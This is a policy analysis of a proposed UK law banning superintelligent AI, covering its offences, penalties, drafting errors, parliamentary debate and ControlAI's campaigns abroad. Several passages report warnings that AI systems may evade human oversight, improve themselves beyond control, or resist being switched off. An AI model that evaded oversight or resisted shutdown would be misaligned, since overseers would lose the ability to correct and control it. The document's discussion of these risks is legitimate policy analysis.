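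The successor project would be harder to defend. The model chose the methods, and nobody approved them before each stage, so the laboratory was doing automated AI research. That is an offence under section 14 and also counts as facilitating the development of an ASI system under section 7. The laboratory could have avoided both charges by having its staff approve each stage in advance.

Section 9 would apply only if the coding model was itself an ASI system. A prosecutor could argue that it was one if it could shut down the electricity grid while evading the police, even though most people wouldn't call a good hacker a superintelligence. Section 3 doesn't require the system to be able to defeat the army as well.

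The maximum fine for one offence would be £200 million, because 10% of the laboratory's £2 billion annual turnover is more than £18 million. Because the successor project was a continuing offence, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of the laboratory's average daily turnover of about £5.48 million. That is up to about £274,000 a day, or £27.4 million over 100 days, which would bring the total to about £227 million. A second conviction for the same project could in theory double that total, though judges try not to punish people twice for the same conduct.

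The draft also treats each day of a continuing offence as a new offence. A court would probably still not apply a new £200 million limit each day, because that would make the separate daily fine unnecessary.

The £18 million figure is the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below £180 million. A start-up with sales of £5 million could be fined more than three times its annual sales. A very large company would face a much higher maximum if the court convicted the parent and not only its London subsidiary. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would have been about $35 billion.

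The laboratory's staff would also be at risk of prosecution. Under section 22, anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in the activities behind it, is treated as having committed it too. Employees would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in those activities, could not reasonably have known about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. An engineer who understood the successor project, objected to it and kept working could not use this defence, because they knew about the project. The judge would have to consider the engineer's seniority and any cooperation with investigators in sentencing, so life in prison would be very unlikely.

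After a conviction, the court would have to order the destruction of the relevant models, data and hardware unless investigators needed them. But the draft's definition covers only those used in, or produced by, the development or operation of an ASI system. If the coding model wasn't an ASI system and its successor was never finished, the laboratory could argue that it should keep both.

### What could ministers do?

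The Home Secretary could designate companies that supply or control compute in the UK, starting with those that have a significant share of the national total. Each designated company would have to keep a register of its customers, how much compute they used and, as far as it knew, what for. It would also have to report regularly on its total capacity and its largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it suspected that someone was using its compute to commit an offence. This duty has no minimum amount of compute, so it could apply to a university department that lends out a few AI chips.

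Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and run their own tests on AI systems. The draft doesn't require a warrant. Inspectors could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping detailed results. This is a sensible precaution, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop work if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to an ASI system. They could also stop work with an emergency direction, even if nobody had broken the law, if a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. A direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice and doesn't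 require anyone to explain it to Parliament. It creates no right of appeal against either measure. A company could still seek judicial review, but judges mostly ask whether a minister acted lawfully, and are reluctant to second-guess a judgment about national security.

Giving the Home Secretary so much power over AI companies is unusual. Sobel's LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed the AI Security Institute as the regulator, much as the blueprint had. The draft does, however, let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to another public authority.

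Ministers would also decide much of what the law covered. Most regulations would use the negative procedure, under which they stand unless Parliament votes against them. Before setting the precautions, the Home Secretary would have to publish the evidence that they were adequate and went no further than necessary, then review it at least every six months. These duties are a real safeguard, and some flexibility is unavoidable because AI changes faster than Parliament can pass laws.

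But ministers could also do too little. Skills and research goals become precursors only when the Home Secretary lists them, and the draft sets no deadline for the first lists. Until those lists are published, only the direct ban on ASI systems would have much effect. This matters because the government opposes the bill and is looking at narrower measures, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Someone could ask a court to make the Home Secretary publish the lists, but that would take time.

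### How much is a "material improvement"?

Under section 13, an improvement in a skill is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The Home Secretary could set thresholds, but they would count only as evidence. AI systems are improving so fast that almost every new model could show a material improvement. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That rate amounts to more than fivefold growth in a year, and he added that most of the latest models were well ahead of the trend. A company that released one leading model a year would therefore trigger the presumption of substantial risk each time, unless it kept hacking skills out.

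The other skills cover some ordinary products. An AI system that trades shares with little supervision can direct financial assets, and an improved version could direct more of them. A developer who deliberately improved it would be carrying out activity "designed to produce" a better precursor skill, which is enough for the intentional offence in section 7. An AI that designed delivery vans by itself might raise the same problem, since a van is a vehicle that can cause physical harm. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring such cases, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that because the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

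ControlAI doesn't intend any of this. In December 2025, before the draft existed, Miotti told Friedman that countries should restrict the precursors to superintelligence and leave harmless specialised AI alone. Sobel made a similar distinction in the Commons. Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", whereas superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right". The draft partly follows this aim by requiring the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but section 7 has no similar requirement. An exemption for specialised systems, or a higher threshold for the intentional offence, would bring the text closer to what its supporters describe.

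### Would it stop security research?

Companies that defend computer networks have good reason to build AI that can attack them. If the AI finds a weakness, the company can fix it before a criminal uses it. Such a company would probably violate section 7 if it deliberately made its AI better at breaking into networks without human help. The client's permission wouldn't help, because the offence depends on what the AI can do, and the same AI could break into a network whose owner hadn't agreed. The section also rules out a defence based on the benefits of the work.

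The company's best option would be to keep people in charge of the important steps, since a tool that needs meaningful human direction doesn't have the skill independently. That would protect many current security products from the ban. But it would put the company at a disadvantage against attackers whose systems worked alone, at any hour and on thousands of targets.

Government researchers would face the same restriction, because both the ban on ASI systems and the rules on precursors bind the Crown (the state), with no exemption for the armed forces or the intelligence services. If the AI Security Institute trained a model further to see how dangerous it could become, it too would be deliberately improving a precursor skill. ControlAI may well want the state to follow the same rules as everyone else, particularly on superintelligence. For testing and defence, a narrow exemption with outside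 supervision would seem safer than making testers either stop their work or break the law.

### Mistakes in the published draft

The published text contains several wrong cross-references. Most look like leftovers from renumbering and would be easy to correct, but a few would change what the law does. Section 20 sets the fine for breaking the precautions but refers to an offence in section 13(7), which is about the Home Secretary's reviews. The offence is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty. Section 6 requires a vote in Parliament before the Home Secretary can add new accelerants, but it refers to its own subsection instead of the one that grants the power. Read literally, it would let the Home Secretary make new kinds of research illegal without that vote, under the weaker negative procedure.

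The bill's other drafting errors are mostly minor. The definition of material autonomy refers to itself, sections 18 and 25 cite a subsection of section 14 that doesn't exist, and section 34 gives the wrong reference for the definition of "reporting period". The list of duties that can justify an inspection includes one of the Home Secretary's own powers and omits the suppliers' duty to report suspicions. British courts can correct obvious slips, but they are more cautious with criminal laws because people need to know what is forbidden.

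The definition of "material" is a bigger problem. It applies only to section 13, but the much more serious offences in sections 7 and 8 also depend on the word. A court would probably use the same definition for those offences, but a defendant facing life in prison would argue against it.

Whistleblowers would also have less protection than ControlAI seems to intend. The Home Secretary would have to give them immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who reported an illegal project might therefore be immune from prosecution for obstructing an inspector but not for helping to build the system. The law could also apply before the protections existed, because it would come into force three months after it passed, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the protections for whistleblowers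 and for companies that report their own accidents.

### Training done abroad

A company commits an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. That work includes technical and organisational steps as well as computing, so a London laboratory couldn't escape the law just by renting servers in Norway. A foreign parent company could also be guilty if it directed illegal work in Britain. But a company that trained a superintelligence entirely in California would commit no offence, and it might not commit one by letting British customers use the system over the internet. Parliament can make some conduct abroad a crime, as it did with bribery, but the UK would struggle to enforce such a law against an American or Chinese company with no staff or property there.

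Sobel accepts this limit, writing in PoliticsHome that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement", but he argues that it would force the government to face the threat. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Lord Browne argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to prohibit it globally. Like Miotti, he argues that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence. But that gives other countries a reason to join whether or not Britain goes first, so a British ban would mainly show that a government was willing to accept the downsides of one itself.

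Browne has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. The draft has no such condition, so Parliament would have to pass another law to lift the ban.

The draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty establishing a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The government would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the ban in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually on the risks and the negotiations. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating aims. Ministers would also need a plan in case someone builds a superintelligence anyway, covering the armed forces, essential services and what to tell the public, and would have to rehearse it every six months.

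These duties could keep the issue on the government's agenda after a change of minister, but no British law can make another country negotiate. The draft requires talks with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but lets the Home Secretary decide whether to talk to China.

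## What have supporters done in Parliament, and how has the government answered?

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech later that month, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and didn't name a bill. By the end of 2025 ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, blamed "competing priorities" in his LabourList article that December.

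Over the following year, ControlAI's supporters raised superintelligence in debates, questions, an amendment, a bill and a letter to the Prime Minister. By November 2026 the government was describing the danger in much stronger terms, but it still hadn't introduced the law it had promised.

### A hundred names and a debate

On 11 December 2025 ControlAI announced that its list of supporters had passed 100. Miotti told Friedman that "more are joining every week". MPs had held a debate the day before the announcement, and ministers have to reply to a debate, though they can ignore an announcement like this.

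Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister gives the last main speech and MPs can't vote on the subject. He quoted the 2023 extinction statement and asked for a cross-party AI bill. He also thanked PauseAI, a separate group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, for helping him prepare, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery.

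Twelve backbenchers then spoke for about three minutes each, mostly about harm that AI is already doing. They brought up fake nude images, scammers who clone a relative's voice, and novels that companies had used to train AI without paying the authors. Only Ben Lake, one of the Plaid Cymru MPs on ControlAI's list, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which he said would need the United States and China to take part.

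Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, called it "naive at best" to think that hostile states would keep to international rules on AI. He also accused the government of repeatedly putting off its promise. He said the Technology Secretary had suggested to a committee of MPs that there would be no general AI law before the next election.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use", which has been the government's main answer ever since. Under this approach, the medicines regulator checks AI in medical devices and the financial regulator checks AI in banks, but nobody regulates the companies that build the underlying models. Narayan said he couldn't predict future legislation. He told Lake that Britain was working with its allies on security standards, and he didn't mention superintelligence.

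A week later another minister, Baroness Lloyd, who speaks on technology in the Lords, said in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". The answer is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She committed the government to nothing beyond the research of the AI Security Institute (AISI). The question predated the debate, so the debate probably didn't prompt her answer.

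### Four rounds in the House of Lords

Peers raised superintelligence with ministers four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, began with a short debate and said ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech. He based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". This was a good choice because ministers can't easily dismiss the head of their own security service as a campaigner.

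Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. These requests closely follow ControlAI's programme. Lord Leong, who replied for the government, didn't directly accept or reject any of them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He agreed that AI has to operate at a scale and speed within human control. As evidence of action, he cited AISI's tests on more than 30 models and up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable.

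Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who has worked on AI policy for years, interrupted to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave developers "a free pass". Leong said the government was still consulting experts about which level to regulate, from the infrastructure up to the finished product. He added that he personally thought it would be hard for one law to cover everything. That is a reasonable objection to a general AI law, but ControlAI is asking for a narrow law aimed at the most powerful systems.

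When an MP asked about the promised bill, Narayan replied on 19 January that the government "does not speculate on legislation", in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A week later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked Baroness Lloyd in the chamber what plans she had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. She replied that people disagreed about what the term meant and whether anyone could build it. Hunt then quoted a warning from AISI, the body she relied on for advice, that in the worst case AI could lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

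Clement-Jones asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it couldn't even publish a consultation. Lloyd said she would keep peers informed if there was one. The Conservative spokesman, Viscount Camrose, asked whether Britain was using its influence abroad to promote AI safety. Lloyd cited the number of trade deals Britain had signed as evidence of its good relationships.

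The last of the four was a question from Baroness Berger on 3 February about when superintelligence would arrive. Leong told her that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. He was less sceptical than Lloyd had been eight days earlier. Berger then asked when the government would regulate, given that AI companies had broken their own safety pledges. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he replied that the government would "legislate where necessary", as long as the law didn't stifle innovation. Ministers had said much the same in December and January, and none had explained what would make a law necessary.

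### The argument over a moratorium

Hunt had also obtained a short debate on 29 January about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he thanked ControlAI for its support. It was the most substantial of the four discussions. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five wanted a moratorium or prohibition and five doubted that one would work or was wise (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

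Hunt argued that countries had agreed treaties in equally bad times, citing the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers 98% of the world's nations. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Clement-Jones added the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and said every country had signed it within two years.

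The precedents are weaker than they sound. The Montreal Protocol didn't reach universal membership until 2009. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. The convention still had value, but a ban on superintelligence would have to avoid such failures, as well as those of nuclear non-proliferation.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She suggested making companies report what they are developing. Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried that Britain would restrict itself while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. He argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources than a nuclear bomb and be easier to hide. That isn't true of today's largest training runs, though better algorithms could make it true. He was also objecting to a moratorium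 by Britain alone, but Hunt had asked for an international one.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who belongs to no party, had consulted colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted the government to consider giving AISI a basis in law and compelling companies to open their models to its testers, which they now do voluntarily. This proposal had more support than a ban, because people on both sides had asked for something like it. In December Mohamed had complained that AISI depended on companies' goodwill, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had asked for compulsory tests before release. Tarassenko's proposal would also fulfil much of the manifesto promise.

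Tarassenko also backed a call by Baroness Harding, a Conservative, for a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. The rule lasted 40 years. Parliament had settled a moral question before the technology arrived, but Warnock's rule could succeed without a treaty because an embryo experiment in another country posed no danger to people in Britain.

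Baroness Lloyd didn't say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She said it was prepared to "take further action", which she couldn't describe in advance, and that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) treats this as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal. Hunt had asked about a system that its makers couldn't control. A strong domestic industry would give Britain more say over the AI it uses, but would do little to protect the country from such a system.

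### The kill-switch amendment

In March 2026 Sobel tried to add a shutdown power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which strengthens security rules for services such as energy, water and health and extends them to data centres. His new clause 12 (NC12) would have let a minister order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency, whether a security threat or an operational failure. ControlAI worked with him on the text and says more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

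The amendment was easier to support than a ban because it did not prohibit anything. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative who backs a prohibition, had asked in January whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power stations. Markham, who opposed a one-sided moratorium, also wanted research into kill switches. Sobel told The Telegraph that the harm from superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike".

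A kill switch would probably be more useful against weaker systems. Fairfax told the Lords that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone switch it off, and if he is right, a minister's order would come too late. A British order also wouldn't stop a system running in another country. It could help against a less capable AI attacking a power grid from a British data centre, though shutting down the data centre would cut off every hospital or bank that used it.

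It is unclear how ministers replied to the amendment or whether MPs voted on it. The bill still hadn't passed eight months later. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a 30 November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, the government promised to pass the bill and listed its main measures, which didn't include a power to shut down data centres. The only amendment it announced would commit ministers to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.

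### Should present harms come first?

Many parliamentarians who want AI regulation don't think superintelligence is the place to start. In the January debate Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer known for her work on children's safety online, argued that AI will escape control because people have built systems for which nobody is responsible and in which nobody can intervene in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Her example was the British state's growing dependence on American technology companies, and she cited a £240 million defence contract Palantir had won that week.

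Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. She worried more about relying on AI for essential services that stop working without electricity. Days earlier, a power cut in Berlin had hit 45,000 households and four hospitals. In the Westminster Hall debate, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley had compared regulating AI itself to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

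Lord Holmes, a Conservative, has been the most persistent advocate of a broader law. His AI Regulation Bill dates from 2023, before ControlAI began lobbying Parliament on superintelligence. On the same day as Berger's question, he again called for a "cross-cutting" law in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). He argued in a Lords debate on 4 June that citizens, creative workers, consumers and investors all needed it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan opened a Commons debate about AI's effects on society and asked for radical changes to tax and welfare, according to Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026).

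Supporters of ControlAI's campaign mostly reply that Parliament can deal with both current harms from AI and superintelligence. Baroness Foster, who signed the letter to the Prime Minister in September, discussed unregulated talking teddy bears and superintelligence in the same speech. Baroness Cass said she shared the concern about children and chatbots but was "even more worried" about superintelligence. Several speakers compared AI with social media, where Parliament acted only after the harm was obvious. They argued that waiting would be worse this time because people might not be able to undo the damage.

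Clement-Jones replied more directly to those who want to regulate only the uses of AI. He said a regulator can't control how people use a system that is more intelligent than the regulator. This is right if such a system is possible, because it could do harm inside the developer's laboratory before anyone had used it. But ministers would still have to decide which law to write first, because parliamentary time is limited and each bill takes months. Sobel said the promise was broken because other matters had come first.

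The government declined to commit to either kind of law. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of Lords questions on 16 July, the minister announced a "regulation for growth Bill" to help the country benefit from AI. When a peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards, the minister repeated that a "context-specific" approach was right. Another peer asked whether the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, knew about and supported this policy. The minister talked about regulators' funding and skills in reply and didn't mention Burnham.

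### Sobel's bill and the September letter

By then Sobel was planning a bill of his own. He wrote in July that Burnham had given AI policy a place in Cabinet and that Britain would chair the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. He wanted AI safety to be part of that presidency. On 8 September he used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce his bill to ban superintelligence.

His speech focused on national security and sovereignty. He called a superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as quoted by Pinsent Masons, and told MPs that "we need to take back control". "Take back control" was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, which suggests he was trying to reach beyond the Labour and Green MPs who usually support regulation.

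The government rejected the bill the same day, saying that it wasn't the "right approach". Figueiredo reports that the government was nevertheless exploring narrower measures aimed at risks to national security, though it didn't say what they were. A shutdown power like NC12 or compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities would fit that description, but ministers had announced neither by the end of November.

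Ministers' earlier answers help explain the refusal. They want to regulate uses of AI, but Sobel's bill would regulate its development. The bill would also make it a crime to build superintelligence, which ministers have treated as too uncertain to define. They also want Britain to compete in AI. Leong had told the Lords that American companies supply most of the best models and that Britain had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to keep its access to them. A law threatening those companies' staff with prison could put the agreements at risk, as well as AISI's voluntary access to new models. Ministers haven't publicly given this risk as a reason, but it may matter a great deal to them.

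On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, who once led the civil service. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. That was an unusually broad group for such a drastic proposal, though only about 5% of the members of the two Houses.

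The letter also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" against the threat. This request was more realistic, because a Prime Minister can put a subject on the G20's agenda without passing a law. The government's public response was about the bill, and its position didn't change.

### What happened on 13 November?

The Commons had set 13 November for the bill's second reading, the first stage at which MPs can debate a bill in full. It isn't clear what happened that day, but MPs very probably didn't debate the bill. Time usually runs out before the House reaches bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, and a single objection can then stop them.

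Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* describes a Friday in 2025 when MPs objected to one bill after another, including bills on hospice funding, the Bank of England's inflation targets and the enforcement of the rule of law. Each was put off until 12 September without discussion. The government opposed Sobel's bill, so one of its whips, who manage its business in the Commons, could have objected to it in the same way. The bill may not even have reached that stage, because a bill can't have a second reading until its text has been printed, and Sobel doesn't appear to have published one.

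If the bill failed at second reading, that would be little evidence of what MPs think of superintelligence, because they wouldn't have voted on the bill. The bill had already given Sobel ten minutes in the chamber and forced the government to state a position.

### The Prime Minister's statement

When he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham went much further than his ministers had. The committee consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees and questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that the Prime Minister warned AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", after which it could improve itself without human direction. This is called recursive self-improvement, and he said people might be unable to understand or control the result.

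He had asked AISI to publish a letter it had sent him the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes AISI's leaders as saying there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. They also told him that companies already use AI to develop new models. OpenAI had valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting the researchers' shares. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports AISI as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

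In January, Baroness Lloyd answered Hunt's question by saying that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable. Ten months later, the Prime Minister was treating loss of control as an urgent problem. He had phoned or met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend to ask how worried they were, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, to pursue its benefits as well as manage its risks. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". It would have four guardrails:

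- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries AISI's help with testing AI models.

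### How close is this to what ControlAI wants?

| ControlAI's demand | The government's position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognise that superintelligence could cause extinction | Warns that people could lose control of AI; the official statement mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence |
| Ban superintelligence in the UK | Doesn't support Sobel's bill |
| Restrict precursors, including automated AI research | Warns about self-improving AI but proposes no limit on the research |
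| Pass binding regulation for the most powerful AI | Asks companies to be transparent and work with AISI; announces no AI bill |
| Give a minister an emergency shutdown power | Wants people to be able to "step in", but announces no new power |
| Negotiate a worldwide ban with inspections | Seeks a G20 agreement with independent checks, but no ban |

Supporters and the government are closest on the international agreement. The signatories of the September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and he has since put AI at the top of its agenda, though not necessarily because of the letter. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries that matter most. But its members decide by consensus, and their declarations aren't legally binding. The coalition of the willing that the letter proposed could adopt stricter rules, but the countries most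 likely to build superintelligence might not join it.

The third guardrail resembles the outside inspection that ControlAI wants, and the last one is compatible with its support for specialised AI in science and medicine. But under ControlAI's draft bill, if a developer failed the check, a minister could order the work to stop and a court could send people to prison. Burnham has so far only asked companies to cooperate with AISI, the voluntary arrangement that MPs were already complaining about in December 2025.

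The largest disagreement is about whether developers must be able to control an AI before they build it. If humans must always keep control, and AISI is right that nobody has a reliable way to keep it, then it seems to follow that companies should not build much more powerful systems until somebody finds one. ControlAI draws that conclusion. Burnham has accepted both premises, or something close to them, but he hasn't asked any company to stop. His first guardrail could become a condition developers must meet before training a new model, or remain a goal that companies promise to work towards while they keep building. AISI's proposed standards will be the first real indication of which he means.

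## Has the method worked outside the UK?

ControlAI needs governments besides Britain's to act. In 2025 it began using the Direct Institutional Plan in Canada and the United States, and it has also briefed politicians in Germany. The method has worked best in Canada, where 33 lawmakers backed an international ban on superintelligence in June 2026. Most of the figures below come from ControlAI or from lgonza's evaluation, whose authors have ties to ControlAI.

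| Country | Work began | Staff | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | December 2024 | About 3 | More than 150 by June 2026 | More than 125 by July 2026 |
| Canada | Around August 2025 | 1 main adviser | More than 120 by mid-2026 | 33 in June 2026 |
| United States | Mid-2025 | About 1.2 | 18, plus staff at more than 90 offices, by May 2026 | No count given |
| Germany | Not known | Not known | Not known | 1 in April 2026 |

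### One adviser in Canada

Samuel Buteau leads the Canadian work. He used to be a safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. There he worked with Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose warnings ControlAI shows to lawmakers. So he can speak about AI with some authority of his own, which García Martínez says she lacks in London.

ControlAI says that Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. According to the evaluation, one staff member met 100 in about nine months, or 11 a month. The three-person British team held about ten meetings a month, so the Canadian operation was roughly three times as productive per person. The real difference is probably smaller, because the British advisers also spent time on debates and amendments.

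The Canadian campaign went public at the start of June 2026. Its supporters call for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's list of supporters had 13 entries at launch, representing 33 lawmakers. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all 21 MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec independence party. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, but one of those MPs now sits as an independent and signed separately.

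This was a useful success, since ControlAI has no comparable endorsement from a whole party in Britain. But it is weak evidence of what each of the 21 MPs thinks. The other 12 supporters are four Conservative MPs, three Liberals, the independent and four senators. All three Liberals (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault) are former cabinet ministers, which may help because their party is in government, though none was a minister when they signed.

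If more than 120 briefings produced 12 individual signatures, the rate was about one in ten. Even counting the whole Bloc, it was below three in ten, compared with almost half in Britain. However, the Canadian list was new, and ControlAI may not have asked people it met in 2025 to sign anything. The campaign also started with 29 supporters in Canada's House of Commons, about 8% of MPs, whereas the British campaign had about 7% after sixteen months.

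### The committee hearings

ControlAI says it has appeared before four Canadian committees. These were the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications, and the House of Commons committees on ethics and on industry.

Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour on 1 December 2025. Both appeared for Conjecture, which Leahy still ran, but Leahy said he advised ControlAI and Alfour said he had helped to found it. According to the committee's transcript, *Evidence* (2025), Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban that also restricts precursors, and prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its own soil. Of these requests, the public statement that ControlAI launched six months later explicitly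 includes only the one for negotiations.

Nine months before ControlAI's British draft bill came out, Alfour, speaking for himself, said every country would benefit from banning superintelligence at home, whatever others did. But some precursors, such as data centres and hacking skills, are also valuable in themselves, and he thought no country should bear the disadvantage of restricting those alone. The draft bill would restrict AI hacking skills in Britain even if no other country did the same, so a British minister could reasonably quote Alfour against it.

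One MP, Mr Hardy, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others carried on. Alfour began with ControlAI's usual reply, that no country could control a superintelligence, but the chair cut him off before he could explain how to get other countries to agree, the harder part of the question. Another MP, Ms Lapointe, asked how much Canada's new AI safety institute mattered. Alfour replied that it was important but that the time for only measuring had passed, because AI systems were already good at persuading people and hacking. Lapointe told the witnesses she found their comments "very disturbing". Neither MP was on the list of individual supporters in June.

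According to the evaluation, the briefings resulted in "multiple hearings on superintelligence risks". That may be too generous, because both committees were already studying AI. The ethics committee had agreed in September 2025 to a general study of AI and its regulation, and Hardy remarked that earlier witnesses had held very different views. The Senate's transport and communications committee heard from Leahy by video on 15 April 2026 as part of its own AI study, alongside Emily Laidlaw, a professor of cybersecurity law (Senate of Canada, 2026). ControlAI presented its argument to these committees, but that is a smaller achievement than persuading them to investigate superintelligence.

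The Canadian government announced a national AI strategy on 4 June, the day after the campaign's launch. The NDP (2026), Canada's main left-wing party, complained that the strategy was "heavy on hype" and would greatly increase business use of AI without the right guardrails. The strategy suggests that Buteau's supporters are asking for something quite far from the government's priorities. It isn't a response to the campaign, since ministers must have settled it before the launch.

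### A single name in Germany

The German campaign has produced very little in public. In April 2026 ControlAI's German page listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. The page's statement called protecting Germans from superintelligence a national security priority, then said that "Canada should negotiate" the international ban. The page also invited members of the House of Lords to sign and offered them a draft bill that ControlAI had presented to 10 Downing Street.

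ControlAI had evidently copied the text from its other campaigns and hadn't finished adapting it. The page therefore looks more like a draft than a campaign that German politicians considered and rejected. Mieves presumably supports a ban negotiated by Germany, but the text next to his name didn't include that demand. The evaluation confirms that ControlAI has met German parliamentarians but doesn't give a number.

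### How much will lawmakers sign?

British signatories ask for binding regulation, while Canadian signatories ask for a prohibition. At first sight, the Canadian list suggests that ControlAI was too cautious in starting with a milder request in Britain.

But the Canadian request is easier to accept in some ways. Its signatories ask the government to start negotiations, which would cost Canadian companies nothing unless other countries agreed to a treaty, whereas binding regulation could impose costs on British companies as soon as it passed. Unlike the UK statement, the Canadian one also defines superintelligence, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. Hardly any politician would defend building such systems. The main disagreement is over whether companies are about to build them, and a lawmaker can sign without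 a firm view on that.

Local politics and timing mattered too. ControlAI built the British request around Labour's manifesto promise, and wrote it before knowing whether lawmakers would accept the word "extinction". When it launched the Canadian statement, it had more than a year of evidence that they would.

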